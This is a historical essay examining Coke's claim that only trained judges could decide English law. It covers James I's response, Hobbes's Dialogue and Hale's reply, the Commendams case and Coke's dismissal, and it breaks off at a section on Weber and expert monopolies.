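James's claim to have served a double apprenticeship in English law did more damage to Coke's position. He said he had spent the first seven years learning and the next seven waiting for a suitable occasion to speak. To Coke's maxim that nobody is born a craftsman, he could reply that people become craftsmen by serving an apprenticeship, and that he had served two.

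This claim is open to obvious doubts. An apprentice works under a master who can reject his work, and nobody in England could reject James's. James had never argued invented cases at an Inn of Court or drafted pleadings. Fourteen years is also less than the twenty that Fortescue thought a judge needed. But James had watched the courts closely, as he told the judges, and Coke said observation was one of the three sources of artificial reason.

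More importantly, these doubts are only about whether James had qualified, and anyone who raises them accepts that a king could qualify. If a king is excluded only because he doesn't know the law, he can no longer be excluded once he has studied it, and the judges cannot avoid this by requiring a few more years of study. Coke would have had to rely on his arguments about the courts and appeals. James did not press the point. He told his audience that he sat there "not iudicially, but declaratorily", and he used the occasion to instruct the judges, not to try a case.

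### Two months to learn the law

Hobbes thought that a double apprenticeship was far more than anyone needed. He argued this in the *Dialogue*, an imagined conversation about English law between a Philosopher and a Lawyer. He wrote it in old age, after the Restoration of 1660, and it circulated in manuscript before it was first printed in 1681, two years after his death. Yale (1972), in *Hobbes and Hale on Law, Legislation and the Sovereign*, cites a report by Hobbes's friend John Aubrey that Sir John Vaughan, who held Coke's former office of chief justice of the Common Pleas, owned a copy and much admired it.

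In Hobbes's *Dialogue*, the Philosopher questions the statement in Coke's commentary on Littleton that nothing contrary to reason can be law. If that is so, he says, anyone can call a law unreasonable and refuse to obey it. The Lawyer answers in Coke's own words that this means artificial reason. Coke's doctrine is useful here because it stops each subject from testing the law against his private opinions. Hobbes wanted to stop this too, but he thought Coke had chosen the wrong people to judge whether a law is reasonable.

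The Philosopher makes one claim about skill and another about authority, and they need separate answers. On skill, he claims that artificial reason does not exist. Law takes much study, he says, as any science does, but people study it with the same natural reason they use for everything else. He concludes that other men can become as fit to judge as Coke was, and that he could prepare himself for the office "within a month or two".

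The Philosopher arrives at this figure by dividing the law into two parts. The common law, by Coke's own account, is nothing but reason, which the Philosopher already has. The statutes are in print, with indexes, and he thinks a man could learn a great deal from them in two months. The Lawyer objects only that he would make a poor pleader. The Philosopher cheerfully agrees, because he thinks a pleader needs a talent for twisting words and misleading juries, which a judge does not need.

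In this argument, the Philosopher keeps the reason in Coke's definition but drops the long study. A judge with two months' preparation who had to decide on a gift of a farm "to A for life, then to A's heirs" would find nothing useful in an index of statutes, because the rule came from decided cases. He would follow his natural reason and give the farm to the heirs, and somebody who had bought it from A on good legal advice would lose it.

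Hobbes half admits that judging is harder than this. When the Lawyer warns that a judge should keep close to the words of a statute, the Philosopher replies that a judge may depart from the words if he keeps to the meaning. He says a learned man, "such as judges commonly are", can find the meaning from the preamble, the date and the troubles the statute was supposed to cure. That is good advice, but following it takes a fair amount of knowledge of legal history.

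Hobbes did not keep to his own timetable either. According to the European Hobbes Society's *On David Dyzenhaus*, the library he used at Chatsworth had a complete run of common-law statutes and reports, including Coke's. Yet Hexter (1980), in *Thomas Hobbes and the Law*, finds that Hobbes often misstated the arguments he was attacking or missed Coke's point altogether. Hexter plainly sympathizes with the lawyers and calls the *Dialogue* "windy, inept and unpersuasive". But if he is right about even some of these mistakes, one of the ablest men in Europe got the law wrong despite having a good law library and many years to use it.

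Hobbes also asked for much more study in his own subject. In *Behemoth*, his history of the civil wars, he denied that "a good natural wit" was enough to teach someone his duty to his ruler. Hexter points out that Hobbes called knowledge of this duty a science, which people had to learn "by deep and careful study" or from masters who had studied it deeply. It is hard to see why someone would need deep study to learn the duty to obey the law but only two months to learn the law itself.

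### What practice adds

Sir Matthew Hale gave the best contemporary answer to Hobbes. He had trained at Lincoln's Inn and became chief justice of King's Bench in 1671, according to the Acton Institute's *Matthew Hale*. James had removed Coke from the same office. Hale read the *Dialogue* in manuscript and wrote a short reply, his *Reflections*, before he died in 1676. Nobody printed the reply until 1921.

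Hale conceded that everyone has the faculty of reason, although some people have more of it than others. But he pointed out that "reason" can also mean the way the parts of a subject fit together. Berman explains this with a watch, which runs because of how the spring and the hands are connected. A third kind of reason develops when a person applies the faculty to one subject for a long time and becomes used to it. This kind makes someone a mathematician, a physician or a lawyer, and it does not carry over well to other subjects. Hale's example was Cicero, an excellent orator and a good moralist, but only an ordinary statesman and a worse poet.

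Hale's account of artificial reason is better than Coke's, though Hale did not use the phrase. He did not need to assume that lawyers have a special faculty that others lack. He could agree with Hobbes that people learn law by natural reason and still deny that they learn it quickly.

Hale also explained why law is especially hard. Untrained people largely agree that a judge should be just, but agree much less about what justice requires in a particular dispute. He wrote that "scarce two moral actions in the world are every way commensurate", so a principle that settles one case may not settle the next. He therefore thought, presumably with Hobbes in mind, that moral philosophers made the worst judges, because they were used to fine distinctions and lost touch with the ordinary measures of right and wrong.

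Hale's other argument is harder to resist because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of philosophers. Some law consists of facts about what the people of a particular country have decided. In England, land went to the eldest son unless local custom differed. A deed that gave land to a man "for ever" gave it to him only for life if it left out the word "heirs". Hale said that the most refined brain under heaven could read Plato, Aristotle and the laws of the Jews and never discover these rules, since the English had made them by custom or statute and might have made different ones. People can learn such rules only by looking them up or asking somebody who knows.

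Hexter thinks that Hobbes and Hale reached an impasse because they had irreconcilable ideas of how to study human affairs. Hobbes wanted to reason about them as a geometer does, from a few premises that nobody could deny. Hale accepted that law could never be as certain as geometry, but he attributed this to the variety of human actions rather than to lawyers' methods. Hexter may be right about their philosophies, but Hale clearly has the better argument on the narrower question of whether two months' study would make a competent judge.

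His argument has limits, because English courts already gave part of the work to untrained people. In the Edmonton case, a jury decided that the custom was ancient and that the parishioner had been handing over lambs for twenty years. Fitting a general description to particular facts is close to what Hale thought so difficult, yet courts left much of it to twelve laymen. Training matters most in finding the rule and knowing how it connects with other rules.

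Hale's account would not have ruled out James as a judge either. If skill comes from exercise, anyone who does the exercise can acquire it. Hale also agreed with Coke that long experience exposes faults in a law which the wisest council could not have foreseen. But he meant experience spread over centuries, which no one judge had lived through. Thomas Hedley, a common lawyer whom Berman quotes, had told Parliament in 1610 that "Time is wiser than the judges". This is an argument for following old decisions, which a king could also do.

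### What makes someone a judge

The Philosopher's claim about authority is much stronger. "It is not wisdom, but authority that makes a law", he says, and he applies this to Coke. Whatever Coke's powers of reason, he "was not thereby a judge, but because the King made him so". Even the Lawyer accepts part of this. He says Solon devised the laws of Athens but the people's supreme court made them law, and that Justinian, not the Roman lawyers, gave the imperial code its force.

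This distinction is hard to fault. A barrister in the public seats may know more law than the judge, but his opinion doesn't decide the case. The need for authority is even clearer when the experts disagree. The judges of the Common Pleas and King's Bench had all spent twenty years or so acquiring artificial reason. The two courts had still disagreed about prohibitions for a man with only one witness, and more learning would not have shown the litigant which court to obey.

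Judges had argued about this long before Hobbes. Yale cites a case of 1345 in which Justice Hillary said that law was the will of the justices, and Justice Stonor replied that law was what was right. Coke's account of the law puts him on Stonor's side. But someone still has to decide what is right in each case, and if the judges decide it and nobody can correct them, the law is in practice more or less the will of the justices, as Hillary said.

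Hobbes had made this point in *Leviathan* in 1651. In the chapter *Of Civil Laws* he noted that lawyers treated a custom as law only if it was reasonable, and that they wanted to abolish bad customs. He replied that judging what is reasonable "belongeth to him that maketh the law". This is awkward for Coke because, although a judge needs knowledge to report what the custom is, one who throws out customs he thinks unreasonable is also choosing what the law will be, and his knowledge does not explain why that choice is his. James said much the same in 1616 when he reminded the judges that their office was to declare law and not to make it.

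Hobbes went further and held that the authority to make law was the king's, and that the king's reason, not the judges', was therefore the soul of the law. Hexter notes that in the *Dialogue* Hobbes also thought it proper for the king to sit as a judge in any of his courts. Neither claim follows from the distinction between wisdom and authority. If learning does not give judges their power, that power could come from Parliament, from custom or from the settled system of courts. Hobbes needed a separate argument to show that it all belonged to the king.

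He argued that peace depends on having one ruler whom nobody can overrule. The Philosopher concludes from this that although English kings had promised by statute not to tax their subjects without Parliament's consent, a king may and should ignore that promise if he himself judges that it prevents him from protecting his people.

Hale thought it madness to design a government around emergencies. He compared it to living every day on agaric and rhubarb, two strong purgatives, because they help a sick man once in seven years. He also denied that English kings had ever held such power. According to Berman, Hale distinguished three ways in which law can bind a ruler: by directing him, by voiding his acts and by coercing him. The law can direct the king, because he swore at his coronation to keep it, and it can make his acts void if they break it. It cannot coerce him, because nobody may use force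 against him.

Yale reports that most scholars followed the legal historian William Holdsworth in thinking that Hale had missed the point. Hobbes was defining what a sovereign must be, and Hale answered by describing the king of England. This criticism is reasonable if the dispute is about the nature of sovereignty. But Coke and James had argued about who could decide English lawsuits, and answering that question requires a description of England.

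Hale's description, however, does not give the judges final authority. He said that a royal act against the law was void, but that again raises the question of who decides whether an act is against the law. According to Berman's summary, Hale also listed deciding the jurisdiction of courts among the king's own powers, which is nearly all that Bancroft had asked of James in 1605. Although Hale was defending Coke's doctrine, he seems to have conceded the point over which the church courts and the common-law judges first quarrelled.

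### What the lawyers gained

In the *Dialogue*, the Lawyer says nobody should blame Coke for drawing as much authority to his own profession as he lawfully could. Others did blame Coke and his colleagues for this, and for drawing money to the profession too. After Charles I's execution in January 1649, many pamphleteers attacked the common lawyers, most of whom had kept their business through the fall of the monarchy.

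Warr, in *Corruption and deficiency of the lawes of England soberly discovered* (1649), found English law "too light" on three counts, arguing that it originated in conquest, followed a corrupt will instead of justice, and ended in trouble and bondage for the people. His last subject was the corrupt interest of lawyers. In the same year an anonymous writer, who called himself a "lover of Englishmens freedomes", set out to show how the law came to be in an unknown tongue. In 1654 the preacher John Rogers called for freedom from the "Norman and Babylonian yokes" and thought that the lawyers' interest had rested on corruption from the start.

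Some of these critics wanted laymen to do the judges' work. One of the treatises in Jones's *Seven Treatises in Reference to the Reforming of the Law and Lawyers* (1652) is titled "Jurors, Judges both of Law and Fact". Jones probably had a personal grievance, since he was a prisoner in the Fleet, a London prison that held many debtors, and his *Lawyers Unmasked* (1653) attacked arrest for debt. John Lilburne, the leader of the radical Levellers, kept the statutes open beside him in Newgate prison and explained them to poor visitors. The lawyer William Prynne sneered that Lilburne was promising to teach them the law of England in a few days. If Prynne reported this fairly, Lilburne allowed even less time than Hobbes did.

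Lawyers certainly profited from the difficulty of the law, and judges who lived partly on fees had little reason to simplify it. But this does not show that an untrained person could do their work, just as a surgeon who overcharges his patients may still be the only man in town who can set a leg. To show that the skill was a sham, the reformers had to show that the law would be easy if lawyers stopped complicating it.

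The Commonwealth partly tested this. Parliament's *An Act for turning the Books of the Law*, dated 22 November 1650, required all law reports and other law books to appear only in English, and all court proceedings to be in English from the following Easter term. Clerks had to use ordinary legible handwriting instead of a special script called court-hand. Anyone who broke the rules would forfeit £20, half of it to whoever sued for the money. The Act was still in force when the Twelfth Reports appeared in 1656, so the printer needed a translator. English readers first met Coke's words to James about artificial reason in this book, which had to be in English because of a campaign against lawyers' secrets.

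The reformers were right that the language of the law kept people from learning it. Even lawyers could make mistakes, as Cromwell's lawyer did when he relied on a bad translation of the French in Edmund Denny's case. But "to A for life, then to A's heirs" is already in plain English, and translation doesn't show a reader that the words have a technical meaning. English law books let more people study the law, but they still had to study it.

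The restored monarchy did not keep the Commonwealth's laws, and the courts went back to their old languages for another seventy years. Parliament required English again in the *Proceedings in Courts of Justice Act* of 1731. Its preamble repeats the reformers' complaint almost exactly, that people in court could not understand what lawyers said for or against them, and that only practising lawyers could read the handwriting.

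Coke did more than most of his profession to let untrained people read the law. He published the *First Part of the Institutes* in English twenty-two years before Parliament's Act, and printed a translation beside Littleton's French. He said he wanted people of any rank or profession to be able to read it, since ignorance of the law excused nobody. If his only aim had been to protect a trade secret, he would not have written the textbook in English. But he wrote his *Reports* in French, and in one of their prefaces he had defended the old practice of keeping the law out of the common language, because unlearned readers might misunderstand it and harm themselves.

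Opening the law books to laymen also gave them only limited power. A landowner who had read *Coke upon Littleton* could check his lawyer's advice and perhaps notice when he was being cheated, but he still could not overrule a judge. Coke was willing to share his knowledge of the law but refused to let James decide cases.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who was born in 1748 and trained as a barrister, made the charge of self-interest more precise by writing of "Judge and Co.", as though judges and lawyers were partners in a firm. Complicated rules and needless steps brought in fees, and the judges, who shared in the profit, controlled the procedure and could have simplified it. This does not require any individual lawyer to be dishonest. Bentham wanted to replace the common law with a written code that ordinary people could read, which is close to what James had admired in Denmark.

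The common lawyers' best defence was that trained judges made the law predictable. Hale argued that people needed settled rules so that they would not live under "the unknown, arbitrary uncertain judgment" of particular persons. A merchant buying a farm, for example, doesn't much care whether the rule about heirs is wise, but before he pays he needs to know that every judge will read the grant in the same way. A king who decided each case by his own good sense might reach fairer results in some of them, but buyers could not predict how he would read a grant, so they could not buy land safely.

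Bentham replied that judges made common law as a man makes law for his dog, by waiting until the dog does something wrong and then beating it. When a question is new, nobody can know the rule until a court announces it, and the loser is held to a rule he had no way of finding. This objection is serious where the law is unsettled, but much weaker for a rule like the one about heirs, which lawyers had known for generations and could explain to any client who paid for advice.

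Predictability is a good reason to want judges who know the old decisions and follow them. It is also a reason to reform a law that only specialists can predict. Hale accepted both points, and under Oliver Cromwell he headed a commission on law reform. But predictability does not settle who should have final authority over the law. Parliament could change a rule for the future without harming anyone who had already relied on it, and a king who kept strictly to precedent would be as predictable as a judge.

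### Skill without the last word

An untrained person could not have judged most of these cases as well as a trained judge. James did not claim otherwise, since he said he had been trained. Hobbes did, but land law alone refutes him. The reformers showed that some of the law's difficulty was unnecessary, and a clearer law would have taken fewer years to learn, but it would still have taken some.

The judges' claim to have the final say on what the law was is much weaker. James's answer defeats it if it rests on the king's ignorance, because a king can learn the law. If it rests instead on the judges' learning, Hobbes's distinction defeats it, because learning does not give anyone an office. The charge of self-interest is strongest where the judges set the limits of their own jurisdiction, as they did with prohibitions, since they gained from every case they kept. These objections do not give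 the king the final say, but whoever has it needs a better claim to it than knowing more law than other people.

In practice, the Commonwealth separated the decision to use English in the courts from the work of translation. Parliament made the decision against the habits of the whole legal profession, but then found that it could not translate the writs by itself. In April 1651 it referred the job to its Speaker and the judges, and added that a mistranslation would not count as a legal error.

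## Did the judges' claim restrain James I and later monarchs?

In November 1608 James had sent both sides away to look for precedents. He held more conferences with the common-law judges, the church judges and the bishops into 1609, but these ended in bad temper and settled nothing. Meanwhile the common-law judges went on issuing prohibitions. Keane (2015), in *Sir Edward Coke*, says Coke's court sent a new one to the High Commission the morning after James lost his temper. Keane, an Australian High Court judge, took this from a popular biography, and the timing may be embellished. But he also describes Coke sending prohibitions to Chancery and the admiralty court in later years, so the king's anger had evidently not frightened him into stopping.

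James then tried promoting Coke. When the chief justice of King's Bench died in 1613, Sir Francis Bacon, the philosopher and Crown lawyer who had been Coke's rival since the 1590s, suggested giving Coke the post. Bacon thought the prospect of a seat on the Privy Council would make Coke "turn obsequious". Robinson (2023) notes in *Chief Justice Coke* that the new post ranked higher but paid less. It also took Coke away from the court where subjects brought their property disputes. Coke got his seat on the council, but within three years he was defying the king again.

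### The Commendams case

In 1616 the judges were hearing a dispute about a commendam, a grant that let a clergyman, typically a bishop, hold a parish living alongside his main post and keep the income. On its face it was a private lawsuit that depended on two statutes, one of Edward III and one of Henry VIII. But Serjeant Chibborne, the barrister arguing against the grant, also argued that the king could grant commendams only in cases of necessity, and that necessity could never arise, because no clergyman had to offer more hospitality than he could afford.

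James heard about this from the Bishop of Winchester, whom he had sent to listen. On Thursday 25 April, Bacon, by now attorney general, wrote to Coke that the king wanted to consult the judges before they gave their arguments, and that they must postpone the hearing. Coke answered that Bacon ought to write to the judges of every court, and Bacon did. Two days later all twelve judges signed a letter telling James that they had gone ahead with the hearing. They explained that they had sworn to ignore letters contrary to law, to inform the king of them and to carry on.

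This was the judges' strongest stand against James. Coke may have been the only judge who spoke up in 1608, but this time every judge signed a refusal, although their unity lasted about six weeks.

*Selected Writings of Sir Edward Coke, vol. III* (2003) reprints the Privy Council's minutes of what followed. In early June James called the judges before the council and had the letters read aloud, including his reply. In it he wrote that "although wee never studied the common lawe of Englaunde", he knew whatever a king needed to know. About a fortnight later he told Star Chamber that he had served a double apprenticeship in English law.

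The argument depended on whether the case was the king's own. Coke had accepted in *Prohibitions del Roy* that the king could halt his own lawsuit, but the judges said that this one was between two private parties. James replied that one of them was a bishop whose whole claim rested on the royal prerogative. He said that lawyers could dispute his ordinary prerogative, which concerned his private interests, and did so every day in Westminster Hall. But he said that nobody should debate his higher prerogative, which concerned his sovereignty, in open court.

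When James had finished, all the judges fell to their knees and apologised for the form of their letter. Only Coke defended its substance. He said the judges knew that the case, as they meant to handle it, did not affect the king's power to grant commendams. James called it preposterous for them to decide that without asking him first. As in the tithe quarrel, each side claimed the right to decide the limits of its own authority.

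James had the better of some of these exchanges. He pointed out that the judges postponed ordinary cases every term for reasons of their own, and that he had asked for only a short delay. He also asked how it could be unlawful for a king to consult his judges, and the council's clerk recorded that the judges never answered. The practice was old. Keane mentions that under Henry II and his sons, judges often marked cases *loquendum cum rege*, "to be discussed with the king". Coke's main practical excuse was that Bacon's letter named no new date and the law did not let judges adjourn a case without one. James called this sophistry, because the judges could have chosen a date themselves.

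Bacon then argued that the delay was lawful. Coke objected that the king's lawyers were supposed to plead before the judges, not dispute with them, and a little later said that he would not dispute with the king. James replied that if the judges would not argue with him, and his lawyers could not argue with the judges, then "it must not bee disputed" whether the judges did well or ill. This is a sharper criticism of Coke than anything James said about reason, because a judge whose opinion only other judges may question, however much law he knows, cannot be corrected by anyone outside the bench.

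Lord Chancellor Ellesmere then agreed with Bacon. According to the minutes, he asked only that the king's lawyers speak first, and then gave his opinion "cleerely and plainely" against the judges, although Keane mocks him for dodging the question.

James and the council next asked each judge separately whether he would stop a future case if the king thought it concerned royal power or profit and wished to consult the judges. Eleven said yes. Sir Henry Hobart, Coke's successor at the Common Pleas, added that he would always trust the justness of the king's commands. Coke said that when such a case arose, he would do what was fit for a judge to do.

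Lawyers have admired this brave answer ever since, but it was carefully limited. Coke said only that he would decide as a judge when the time came, not that he would refuse. He was holding on to the power to say whether an order from the king was lawful, which James wanted him to give up.

His colleagues conceded much more. They promised to say nothing in the case that might weaken the king's general power to grant commendams, to affirm that power from the bench, and to silence any barrister who questioned the king's high prerogatives. The minutes attribute these promises to all the judges, so Coke apparently joined in them. Two judges who had yet to speak in the case told James what line they would take, and one of them, Sir John Doddridge, said he would conclude that the living was in the king's gift. James then gave the judges leave to continue, and after these assurances he had little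 need to try the case himself.

After the judges had left, the councillors agreed unanimously that the oath was irrelevant because it forbade judges to deny justice but did not mention delay. That may be a fair reading of the oath, but the Statute of Northampton, which Coke had cited in *Prohibitions del Roy*, did forbid royal orders that delayed justice, and the minutes do not record anyone raising it. The fourteen councillors who signed the opinion included Bacon, who had written the disputed order, and Sir Julius Caesar, who had taken notes on the quarrel of 1608. The minutes are therefore the winning side's account, and they make the judges look rather feeble, but the council had no reason to invent Coke's refusal.

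### Chancery and Coke's dismissal

Coke was already in trouble over Chancery, the Lord Chancellor's court. A man who lost a case at common law could ask the Chancellor to stop the winner from enforcing the judgment, on the ground that it was unfair. Coke thought this would make common-law judgments worthless. According to the charges the solicitor general later read out, Coke warned barristers on the last day of Hilary term 1616 that he would shut them out of his court if they signed a Chancery bill after a common-law judgment.

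The same charges accused Coke of bullying a jury, apparently one that had refused to indict people who had gone to Chancery in this way. He had allegedly sent the jurors back three times, threatened to imprison them, questioned them one by one and told them that somebody had tampered with them. Coke replied that the judges had acted by common consent, denied saying some of the words attributed to him and produced his own written account of the day. If the charges were even half true, he had treated the jurors much as James treated the judges.

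James settled the dispute in favour of Chancery on 20 June 1616, in the speech in which he also spoke of his apprenticeship. Six days later Coke told the council that he would not defend the distinction between the two courts, but that if he had been wrong, he had erred in good company. He cited the articles against Cardinal Wolsey, a well-known law book called *Doctor and Student* and an opinion of Elizabeth's judges. He added that there was no danger for the future, because the king had sent word through Bacon that King's Bench should accept no more bills of that kind, and the judges had entered this in their records as an order of the court.

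In 1605 Archbishop Bancroft had asked James to set the boundaries between his courts. James did much the same in 1616, when he set the boundary between Chancery and the common law. Although the common-law judges had claimed in 1608 that only trained judges could decide the law, they did not stop him, and they entered his decision in their own records.

On 30 June the council suspended Coke from its meetings and forbade him to ride the summer circuit, on which judges heard cases around the country. It told him to spend the time correcting his *Reports*, because James had heard that they contained "manie exorbitaunt and extravagant opinions" published as good law. Coke was to bring the corrections to the king privately. Students and judges learned the common law from these books, so James was trying to change what the experts would know as well as what they would do. The council also complained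 that Coke had called himself chief justice of England on his title pages.

In November Bacon sent James a form of discharge for Coke and a warrant for appointing a new chief justice, with the name left blank. The discharge gave no reason beyond "certain causes now moving us". Robinson dates the dismissal to 14 November. James did not have to show that Coke was wrong about the law. Judges gained secure tenure only in 1701.

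### Other lawyers to ask

James could dismiss his most learned judge so easily partly because he had other lawyers to consult. Ellesmere and Bacon were both eminent common lawyers, and each had reasons to disagree with Coke, since Ellesmere ran a rival court and Bacon wanted advancement. James could also turn to the civil lawyers. Sedley (2017), a retired English appeal judge, quotes John Cowell, a professor of civil law, who had heard some people say that the laws were above the king but held that the king was above the law. James never had to set his own untrained opinion against that of every expert, because he could always choose between them, and some depended on him for their careers.

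The judges' learning affected James's behaviour. In the Commendams case he gave reasons, took legal advice, had the oath read from the statute and argued about adjournments. He would have found it harder to insist on the delay he wanted if no respectable lawyer had been willing to call it lawful. But this is a weak limit, because a king who appoints the Lord Chancellor and the attorney general can usually find a lawyer who agrees with him.

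Dismissing Coke did create trouble for James. Coke hoped for several years to return to high favour, and when that failed he became a leader of the opposition in Parliament. In 1621 he tried to make a grant of taxes conditional on the king dealing with grievances, and he helped to impeach Lord Chancellor Bacon for taking gifts from litigants. That December James had Coke locked in the Tower of London and sent an official to seal up his papers. In 1628 Coke played a major part in drafting the Petition of Right.

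Coke had a means of pressure in Parliament that he had lacked as a judge. James needed the Commons' consent to new taxes and could not get it elsewhere if they refused. He dissolved Parliament and imprisoned members, but neither brought in money.

### The king in Star Chamber

James first sat as a judge in England in February 1617, about three months after he dismissed Coke. Two young men named Christmas and Bellingham had arranged a duel and tried to leave the country to fight it. Officials stopped them at Dover, and the Crown prosecuted them in Star Chamber. Both confessed, so James only had to pass sentence.

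James made a long speech, and someone in the audience took down about five and a half thousand words of it. He apologised for its quality, saying that he had a cold and had started thinking about the matter only at ten o'clock the night before. He said that earlier lawmakers had passed no laws against duels because nobody had fought them until recently, and that a king governed chiefly by example. He fined each man £1,000 and sent both to the Tower, then cancelled the punishment a month later.

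That summer, on a visit to Scotland, James sat with the Scottish High Commission and tried ministers who objected to new church ceremonies. The court imprisoned two of them and exiled a third.

James's last case was much harder. The daughter of Sir Thomas Lake, one of the king's secretaries, had married Lord Roos, the grandson of the Earl of Exeter. The couple separated and the two families quarrelled over the manor of Walthamstow. The Lakes accused the earl's young wife of incest with Lord Roos, her step-grandson, and of plotting to poison Lady Roos. Each side sued the other, and one observer put the papers at 19,000 sheets. In 1619 James sat through five days of hearings in Star Chamber, on a chair of state raised above his councillors. The court found that the Lakes had defamed the Exeter family and that Lake had used his office to obtain false evidence. James compared himself to Solomon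 deciding between two women, and Lake, his wife and their daughter to Adam, Eve and the serpent.

By then James had let Coke back onto the Privy Council, and Coke sat on the panel. If he objected to the king's presence, nobody seems to have recorded it. In *Prohibitions del Roy* he had written that a king could sit in Star Chamber only to consult the judges on particular questions. He may have told himself that the court was giving the judgment and James was only presiding. He was certainly willing to help the king in Star Chamber. When the Crown prosecuted Thomas Howard, the dismissed Lord Treasurer, Coke made a speech there citing earlier dismissals of the same kind. Lake and Howard had both signed the council's opinion against the judges in the Commendams case.

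None of these cases required the legal learning that Coke had said James lacked. The duellists had confessed, and the Lake case depended mostly on which witnesses were lying, the kind of question Solomon was famous for deciding. James never tried to decide whether a grant "to A for life, then to A's heirs" made A an outright owner. He may have accepted Coke's point about artificial reason and left technical cases to the judges, but these cases don't show that he did.

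James gave other reasons. He did say that he had waited to learn the law, but also that "a meane cause" was unworthy of him and that he would not sit in cases that were too private or involved people of low rank. On that view, he would have refused to hear a farmer's dispute over hay even if he had understood the law of tithes.

### Why royal judging ended

No monarch of England or Scotland has publicly sat in judgment since the Lake case, but there was very little royal judging in England for Coke to have stopped. Before the meeting of 1608, James's only known attempt at personal justice there was in 1603, on his first journey to London, when he ordered the hanging of a thief who had been cutting purses among his followers. Some people complained that the man had had no trial, but not that the king had given the order. James then went thirteen years without sitting in an English court, five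 before Coke's objection and eight after it. These dates do not suggest that the objection changed much.

Lack of time partly explains this. James spent five days on one family's quarrel and could not do that often, and the speech on duelling shows what happened when he prepared in a hurry. But lack of time doesn't explain why Charles I, who had as much time as his father, never sat at all.

A better explanation is that kings seldom needed to judge, because they appointed the judges, who usually did what they wanted. When the poisoning of the courtier Sir Thomas Overbury embarrassed the court, James left the cases to the regular judges and got his convictions. He had a particular reason to appear in person in his Star Chamber cases, because earlier attempts to stop duelling and misconduct at court had failed. If this explanation is right, the Crown lost very little by leaving cases to trained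 judges.

In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the only English court in which James had acted as a judge. The abolition made it much harder for a king to judge in person again, but it came twenty-two years after the Lake case, and for most of that time Charles could have sat as a judge there and did not. His character probably mattered more in those years. James enjoyed arguing with his subjects in public, as Scottish kings often had, while Charles followed the English custom of keeping his distance.

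Attitudes were also changing by 1641. During the debates on abolition, Henry Montagu, who had succeeded Coke as chief justice in 1616, said that the king had a personal power to judge. A newsletter writer called this "high prerogative language" and reported that many people disliked it. There had been no comparable outcry in 1619. The Earl of Exeter had even asked James to intervene as a judge rather than as an arbitrator. Charles's eleven years of governing without Parliament probably did more to change people's minds than Coke's arguments about the Year Books.

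Coke's report was printed in 1656, too late to explain why Charles I never judged cases. Lawyers had been reading manuscript copies since at least the 1630s, but there is no evidence that a copy reached the king and changed his behaviour. The report could have mattered more after the monarchy returned in 1660. If a king had then tried to judge cases, his critics could have cited the printed opinion of a famous chief justice that he had no such power. No later king seems to have tried, so we can only guess at the report's effect.

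James also missed a chance to keep a judicial role in Parliament. When the Commons moved against Bacon in 1621, he offered to set up a commission from both houses to examine the evidence and report to him, so that he could judge Bacon himself. He never put the plan to the Lords before other business intervened, and they tried Bacon without him. Three years later Henry Elsyng, who was drafting a treatise on Parliament, wrote that judgment belonged to the Lords alone and that the king merely assented. Coke had allowed the Crown a larger role in *Prohibitions del Roy*, which described the king as giving judgment with the Lords' assent.

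### What later lawyers made of the report

By the middle of the eighteenth century, lawyers no longer argued about whether the king could decide cases himself. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69) became the standard introduction to English law, thought that early kings had probably often done so. But he wrote that kings had, by long usage, delegated all their judicial power to their judges, and that only an act of Parliament could now change the courts' settled jurisdiction.

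Blackstone agreed with James that the judges' power had come from the king, but with Coke that only the judges could use it. He answered the claim that a king keeps whatever power he gives to his judges by arguing that centuries of practice had made the gift irrevocable. Coke had never quite answered that claim. Blackstone's argument did not require him to say that no king had judged since the Conquest, or that judging took twenty years of study.

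He also repeated a story that James had once sat in King's Bench and that his judges had told him he could not give an opinion. There is no good evidence that James ever sat there to judge. The story may be an altered account of the 1608 meeting, with the setting changed to a courtroom.

Modern reference works make similar changes. BAILII gives *Prohibitions del Roy* a case number in the style of a present-day King's Bench judgment, although Coke was then a judge of the Common Pleas and no court had decided anything. The student notes in Oxford University Press's *Administration and the principles of the constitution* state that Coke "held" that the king could not decide legal disputes in person, because the separation of powers required him to delegate them to his judges. Coke did not argue from the separation of powers, and Bancroft, not Coke, called the judges the king's delegates.

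Judges who want Coke's support against a government often quote the *Case of Proclamations* rather than *Prohibitions del Roy*, which was printed in the same posthumous volume. In *Miller*, the 2017 case on whether ministers could begin Britain's departure from the European Union without an act of Parliament, the Supreme Court quoted Coke's statement that the king could not change the law by proclamation. An appeal from Trinidad and Tobago used his remark that the king has only the prerogative the law allows him. The legal database vLex reproduces both passages. They limit what a government may do by its own authority and do not concern who may decide a lawsuit.

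Keane sees a resemblance between *Prohibitions del Roy* and a 2005 opinion by Lord Steyn, a judge in the House of Lords. Steyn suggested that the judges had created the supremacy of Parliament as a common-law principle and might one day qualify it. Coke also wanted the judges to decide the limits of the highest authority in the state, but this similarity doesn't show that Steyn was drawing on the case. Keane objects that the judges may have described Parliament's supremacy without having created it.

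The report's fame therefore rests more on textbooks, lectures and histories than on its use in deciding cases, and writers differ in how much they trust it. Sedley sets Coke's version beside the letter that describes Coke flat on all fours, and repeats the legal historian Theodore Plucknett's joke that the king lost his dignity and Coke lost his nerve. Robinson prints the exchange as a dialogue, as if it were a transcript.

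The evidence for the meeting is poor, so it is a bad basis for saying what Coke told James, that all the judges agreed with him, or that Bracton silenced the king. The legal rule depends much less on that evidence, because English law does not require a rule to begin in a properly recorded judgment. Courts treat the *Case of Proclamations* as a source of basic constitutional principles even though, as Falcon Chambers, a set of barristers, points out, it had no hearing and stayed out of print for 47 years. Robinson quotes a judge who admitted that Coke had no authority for one of his statements, but feared that the courts would lose a good deal of their law if they threw out everything Coke had said without authority.

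That is a candid but not very reassuring reason for keeping a rule. In this case there are better reasons, and they would make the rule sound even if Coke had made up the whole conversation. The old statutes promised subjects a regular hearing, Parliament abolished the one court in which James had judged, and no monarch has tried to decide a case in public for four centuries. Coke's argument about appeals also still holds.

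All of this supports what Coke said about the courts. The rule modern lawyers inherited does not depend on artificial reason or long study, so it would apply even to a monarch who was a qualified lawyer.

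## When has a monopoly of expert knowledge restrained other rulers?

James got his way in 1616 because he could dismiss a judge who refused him and consult lawyers who agreed with him. Later rulers have governed larger and more complicated states and have depended far more on trained people. If expertise can restrain a ruler, it should do so where one group has a monopoly of it, meaning that only its members can do some necessary work or are allowed to do it.

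The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wrote the best-known account of how such states work. It is part of *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published in 1921–22 (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021).

### The dilettante and the expert

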